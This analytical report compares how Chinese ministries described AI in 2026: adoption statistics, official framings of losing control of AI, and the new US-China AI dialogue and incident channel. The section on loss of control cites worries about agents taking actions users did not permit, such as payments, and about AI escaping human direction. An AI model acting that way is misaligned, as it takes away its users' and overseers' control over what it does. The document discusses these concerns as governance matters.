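English versions introduce further differences. CGTN's *MIIT minister* (2026) calls the 1.2 trillion yuan the AI sector's "output value", dropping the word "core", and converts it to $165.78 billion. Xinhua had converted it to about $173.9 billion the day before. The $8 billion gap comes entirely from the exchange rates they used.

There seems to be a more serious discrepancy in reports of the share of companies using AI. In March, Xinhua reported in English that over 30% of manufacturers with annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted it. In July, Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) gave the same rate for "major large and medium-sized enterprises", which sounds like a different and more select group.

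The original Chinese wording resolves most of the problem. In March, Li Lecheng referred to 规上制造业企业, manufacturers "above the designated size". Wang Weiming used the full form of the term in July, according to *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) translates it correctly. The *Global Times* version left out manufacturing and made the firms sound bigger than they need to be, since the threshold of 20 million yuan is less than $3 million.

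Some variation remains in the Chinese sources. On 7 July, Gan Xiaobin, a deputy head of MIIT's science and technology department, applied the rate to "industrial" enterprises, a group that also includes mines and utilities (界面, *我国规上工业企业人工智能应用普及率已超30%*, 2026). In October, the statistics bureau gave a different rate, for the use of AI in key scenarios in manufacturing above a designated size (第一财经, *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过1/3*, 2026).

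| Date in 2026 | Speaker | What the Chinese wording counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Li Lecheng, MIIT | Manufacturers above the designated size using AI at the end of 2025 | Over 30% |
| 7 July | Gan Xiaobin, MIIT | Industrial enterprises above the designated size using AI | Over 30% |
| 20 July | Wang Weiming, MIIT | Manufacturers above the designated size using AI | Over 30% |
| 19 October | Mao Shengyong, statistics bureau | Use of AI in "key scenarios" in manufacturing above the designated size | Over one third |

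The table does not establish that adoption grew from 30% to 33%, because the October rate concerns particular uses of AI and "over 30%" is only a lower limit. Adoption could have risen by several points between March and July, or MIIT could have repeated its old result. The statistics bureau may not be an independent check. Alongside the adoption rate, Mao gave three totals for smart factories (56,000, 9,000 and 500, by level) that match MIIT's July totals exactly, so he was probably passing on the ministry's data.

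These rates also depend heavily on what counts as using AI. A Xinhua article that the CAC reposted in November cites survey data in which 40.3% of Chinese companies had adopted agents by the first half of 2026. That would make agents more common among companies in general than AI of any kind is among manufacturers. The surveys probably covered different companies and asked different questions. The same article cites a KPMG survey in which 88% of companies had built agents into their systems but only 24% had made a return on the investment.

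MIIT's figures for computing power are easier to follow over time because the ministry uses one unit and updates the total. China had 1,590 exaflops (quintillion operations per second) of computing capacity for AI in 2025 and 2,185 by the end of June 2026, a rise of 37% in about half a year.

### How officials describe losing control of AI

Chinese texts on loss of control describe at least two problems. An agent may do things its user did not permit, such as making a payment, or AI as a whole may develop in ways that people can no longer direct. Comparing one ministry's warning about the first problem with another's about the second would make the ministries seem to disagree more than they do.

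The fullest treatment comes from bodies that work under the CAC. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, and the emergency response centre CNCERT released the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* on 15 September 2025. It is a technical document with no binding force, but TC260 now uses it to plan technical standards. Sheehan describes it as a broad catalogue of risks with a significant focus on extreme ones, including the loss of human control. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the risks range from false outputs to AI self-awareness, and the remedies include kill switches.

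A third version replaced it in September 2026. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. One of the framework's five principles is about preventing loss of control. But the chapter on principles opens by calling innovation and development the "first priority", and preventing risk the starting point and the goal. An official could quote the document to support either faster development or tighter limits.

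The CAC's own Q&A of May 2026 is narrower. It lists privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioural loss of control" as risks of agents, and links them to agents' independence and extensive permissions. According to Xinhua, the State Council meeting in June called for holding the "bottom line" of AI safety and for a supervision system that adapts to change and treats different risks differently. Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention control.

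MIIT tends to treat the problem as one of engineering. In June 2026 China published seven national standards for connecting agents to one another. More than 70 organisations helped write them at the ministry's request. The standards cover identity codes, how agents find each other and how they use tools. According to 第一财经, agents must be trustworthy, manageable and traceable as well as able to connect. Gan Xiaobin told a meeting on the standards in July that they should drive innovation and speed up large-scale use, and that China should improve the "supporting" norms on safety and ethics (Xinhua).

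Wang Yi used the broadest language of any minister. On 23 October he told two American visitors, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that China and the United States should ensure that AI's development "remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His remark is close to the concern in the preface to Framework 3.0, published a month earlier, but he did not explain how control might fail.

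Wang may have chosen his words partly for his audience, since human control is a familiar theme in Western debates about AI. But the CAC left loss of control out of a text it presented to foreigners, although it had named that risk at home ten weeks before. It presented the text, an initiative on cooperation between agents, to foreign participants at the World AI Conference on 17 July, the same day as the NDRC and MIIT plans. The full text, published by Xinhua, refers to a safety bottom line and a "red line" of human dignity. It even proposes research to move groups of agents from "controllable interaction" to "autonomous coordination". The CAC was not keeping the subject from foreigners, since Framework 3.0 came out in Chinese and English. A list of dangers would not have helped the initiative attract partners, which was its purpose.

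Their different remits better explain the contrast between the CAC and MIIT. The CAC began with political controls on online content, but over the past two years or so it has extended its work to cyberattacks, psychological harm and agents, so it has professional reasons to describe what could go wrong. MIIT's press conferences are about the industrial economy, but it does deal with control when it has to write rules. Its ethics measures require reviewers to ask whether users can "control, guide, and intervene" in a system's basic operation.

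There is little evidence of disagreement over the risks themselves. MIIT and the NDRC signed the agent guidelines, though only the CAC is responsible for the wording of the Q&A. Xinhua's November article lists the same three risks of agents in the same words and order, but presents them as obstacles to wider use, right after poor returns on investment. Officials who want rapid adoption can therefore give the same warning as the CAC.

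A dispute is more likely over who writes the detailed requirements for agents. The committee behind the June standards, which works closely with MIIT, plans more standards on auditing agents and on transactions between agents. TC260, under the CAC, has added its own framework for managing agent risks as an appendix to Framework 3.0. Companies may have to follow both sets of requirements, and a conflict between them would be much stronger evidence of disagreement than any difference in how officials talk about control.

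## The 2026 AI dialogue with the United States

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with the MFA leading the Chinese side. In 2026 they agreed to talk again. The MFA and MOFCOM gave reporters slightly different descriptions of the new dialogue, and neither said who would lead it for China.

### The 2024 delegation and the agreement of May 2026

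According to Sheehan, China's readout of the Geneva talks listed six bodies in this order: the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. The Foreign Ministry led through its department for North America and Oceania, so expertise on the United States apparently mattered more than expertise on AI. The Ministry of Commerce was not listed, although the US Commerce Department took part.

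The second attempt began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026. MFA spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a reporter that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House had not formally announced it, though Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in interviews. The MFA made the agreement public but may not have done most of the preparation. Sheehan mentions reports that Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance, took part in talks with Bessent before the summit to set up the dialogue.

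Bessent's role made it harder to choose who would lead the Chinese side. His usual counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic relations with the United States and used to run the NDRC. Sheehan therefore considered He Lifeng the logical person to face Bessent, and the NDRC a logical choice to lead the delegation. Sheehan thought the most likely alternative was the MFA's arms control department, whose head is the ministry's AI coordinator.

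Two months after the summit, China had apparently not decided which ministry officials to send to the dialogue. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would lead the US side in September and that China would spend the next month consulting internally on who should attend. One anonymous source provided the detail about the consultations.

### The announcements of September 2026

The exchange took place in New York on Sunday, 20 September, during the eighth round of trade talks. He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence, and does not identify who spoke about it for China.

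Four days later, at MOFCOM's regular press conference on 24 September, spokesperson He Yadong gave the exchange a more formal status by calling it the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the spokesperson also promised close communication on follow-up work under the same mechanism.

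Xi and Trump met at the White House a few hours later. In Xinhua's Chinese readout, Xi says that the two sides can "continue" their AI dialogue, which is consistent with MOFCOM's claim that it had already begun. According to the readout, those present included Cai Qi, whose responsibilities include the CAC's parent commission; Wang Yi, who handles foreign affairs; and He Lifeng, who handles the trade talks. The list therefore does not show who would lead the AI dialogue.

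The United States announced the results first. Before the leaders met, its officials had revealed plans for a line to report AI incidents, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out. Late on 25 September, Washington time, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing did not immediately comment, the Manila Times reported in *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

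About six hours after the fact sheet, Xinhua issued a short bulletin, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). It reported that the two countries had agreed to "establish" a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the "next round" in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. It did not attribute this to any ministry.

On 28 September a correspondent for Turkey's Anadolu news agency asked the MFA whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. Guo Jiakun replied that China was willing to keep up exchanges with the United States through "inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels". He repeated that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The SCIO played no visible part in any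 of these announcements.

| | MOFCOM, 24 September | Xinhua, 26 September | MFA, 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the dialogue began | At the trade talks of 20 September | Leaders agreed to "establish" it on the visit of 23–25 September, but November is the "next round" | No date; in May the ministry had announced an agreement to launch it |
| Mechanism | Economic and trade consultations | None named | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI, "and other channels" |
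| Chinese lead | None named for AI; He Lifeng led the trade delegation | None named | None named |

### How far the three accounts conflict

In calling this the "first dialogue", MOFCOM seems to overlook the earlier talks in Geneva. The simplest explanation is that it meant the first under the trade mechanism, and this narrower claim is probably true. The *Global Times* headline omitted the qualification.

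Xinhua's wording is odd in a different way, because two governments cannot hold the "next" round of a dialogue they have only just agreed to establish. The word makes sense if the New York exchange counts as the first round and the leaders then approved a regular series. The American text may have been odd in the same way, because Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also describes a "next exchange" due by November. Both governments were probably working from agreed language. Not all reporters counted New York as the first round. *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), an Anadolu report in The Express Tribune, puts the first talks in November.

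The MFA's phrase probably comes from its own announcement in May, since "government-to-government" and "inter-governmental" are natural translations of the same Chinese term. Each ministry was continuing its own earlier account, which began with the leaders in Beijing for the MFA and with negotiators in New York for MOFCOM. Guo's "other channels" could include the trade talks, so his statement does not contradict MOFCOM's.

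The choice of mechanism could still affect what the two countries discuss. Under the trade mechanism, the same officials would negotiate over AI risks and tariffs, and could be tempted to trade progress on one for concessions on the other. American limits on chip sales would be an obvious subject for MOFCOM to raise. A separate dialogue under the MFA might keep AI safety apart from these disputes, but its officials would have less direct access to Bessent and He Lifeng.

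### "Super intelligence" and the MFA's reply

Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in all government documents. On 25 September he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) report a White House statement that the two leaders had agreed to use the term.

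No Chinese account of the visit confirms that. Xinhua's readout of the White House meeting uses 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, in both Trump's and Xi's remarks. Trump may well have used his preferred term, which was then translated back to the ordinary one.

On the evening of 26 September, the MFA gave a written answer to a question about the change. The Chinese text from the spokesperson's office, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), is three sentences long. It says that the leaders discussed AI in depth, that China takes the US position seriously and respects the US wording, and that the parties can exchange views and "seek consensus" as the technology develops. The reply uses 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") three times, and 超级智能 ("super intelligence") appears only in the question.

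The ministry was politely withholding agreement. It avoided contradicting the White House, but it attributed the wording to the American side alone, and it would have had little reason to propose seeking consensus if Xi had already accepted the new term.

Xinhua's English report, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), has the same substance as the Chinese version but a different emphasis. It opens with China's respect for the American choice, which the Chinese text puts second, after the leaders' discussion. The Chinese text invites discussion in light of the "latest situation" (最新形势), while the English refers to "how the process may evolve", which is further in the future. These are a news agency's editing choices and are too slight to suggest a difference in policy. Foreign headlines focused on the friendlier message of respect, and CNA's *China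 says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) could leave a casual reader thinking that Beijing had accepted the change.

Chinese officials continued to say "AI". Guo did so two days later, as did Wang Yi in his October remarks on human control and the NDRC in its November proposal on safety standards. Xi did too when he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That English readout does not contain "super intelligence". But English readouts can be shorter than the Chinese ones, so it is better evidence of Xi's usage than of how Chinese officials rendered Trump's remarks.

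By contrast, Chinese officials used very similar language on human control. Xi said at the White House in September that humans must keep control of AI. Wang Yi told his American visitors much the same a month later, and Xi repeated it in Shenzhen. Wang was probably following Xi, so his October remark is weaker evidence of an MFA view on how AI might escape control.

### The incident channel

Both governments confirmed they would set up a channel for AI incidents. Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as of 17 November did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

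The fullest Chinese discussion is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The commentary suggests starting with definitions, such as what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. It then proposes rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should follow if a country fails to report one.

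That last proposal would turn a hotline into something closer to an obligation, and no Chinese ministry has publicly supported it. The commentary also does not specify which Chinese body would receive an American warning. The CAC, the MFA and the NDRC could each make a case for the role. A working channel would probably need at least two of them, since the people who can judge a technical report seldom talk to foreign governments.

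### November: a declaration, a summit and a missing round

Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

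Six days later, a reporter asked the MFA whether an AI declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries would affect the meeting. Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and, without naming the United States, said that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive "small circles". About the meeting, she said only that the two sides were in communication, CCTV News reported. She kept the objection to American coalition-building separate from the bilateral talks, much as Guo had done with global governance in September.

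That same Monday, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The leaders still discussed AI on the 19th, but the two governments described the result differently. In Xinhua's English readout, Xi calls for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The English readout does not mention military uses. Xi's call for human control could cover them, but it commits China to much less than the agreement Bessent described.

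Neither account mentions a separate round of the AI dialogue. On 24 November Caixin, a Chinese business outlet, published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri on what the two countries should discuss next. The column's photo caption still described the next dialogue as set for November. No Chinese body is known to have announced the round or described it afterwards.

The round may have been delayed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be a natural new deadline. Or officials may have met without announcing it, or counted their discussions in Shenzhen as the round. MOFCOM's silence would then be a little surprising, because it announced the New York exchange within four days.

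### Division of labour or unsettled leadership

The division of labour between the ministries explains most of which ministry said what. AI came up in trade talks, which MOFCOM was responsible for reporting, and the MFA made its most general statement in reply to a question about global governance. Neither ministry had to claim the dialogue as its own to make these statements.

Ordinary diplomatic vagueness could explain why nobody named a lead, especially if the two governments had agreed on a short text that left the subject out. But the United States was open about Bessent's role, and China had listed its delegation in 2024. The report of internal consultations in July also suggests that who would lead was still undecided only two months before the New York talks.

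He Lifeng probably had political charge of the first exchange because he was already negotiating with Bessent. The choice of a ministry to run the regular dialogue was probably still unsettled, or at least unannounced. This could be true without a quarrel between the MFA and MOFCOM. MOFCOM makes little AI policy and may not want the job, and the NDRC, which Sheehan favoured, has not publicly claimed it. A Chinese readout that lists participants in order, as the one from Geneva did, would be much better evidence than anything the spokespeople have said so far.
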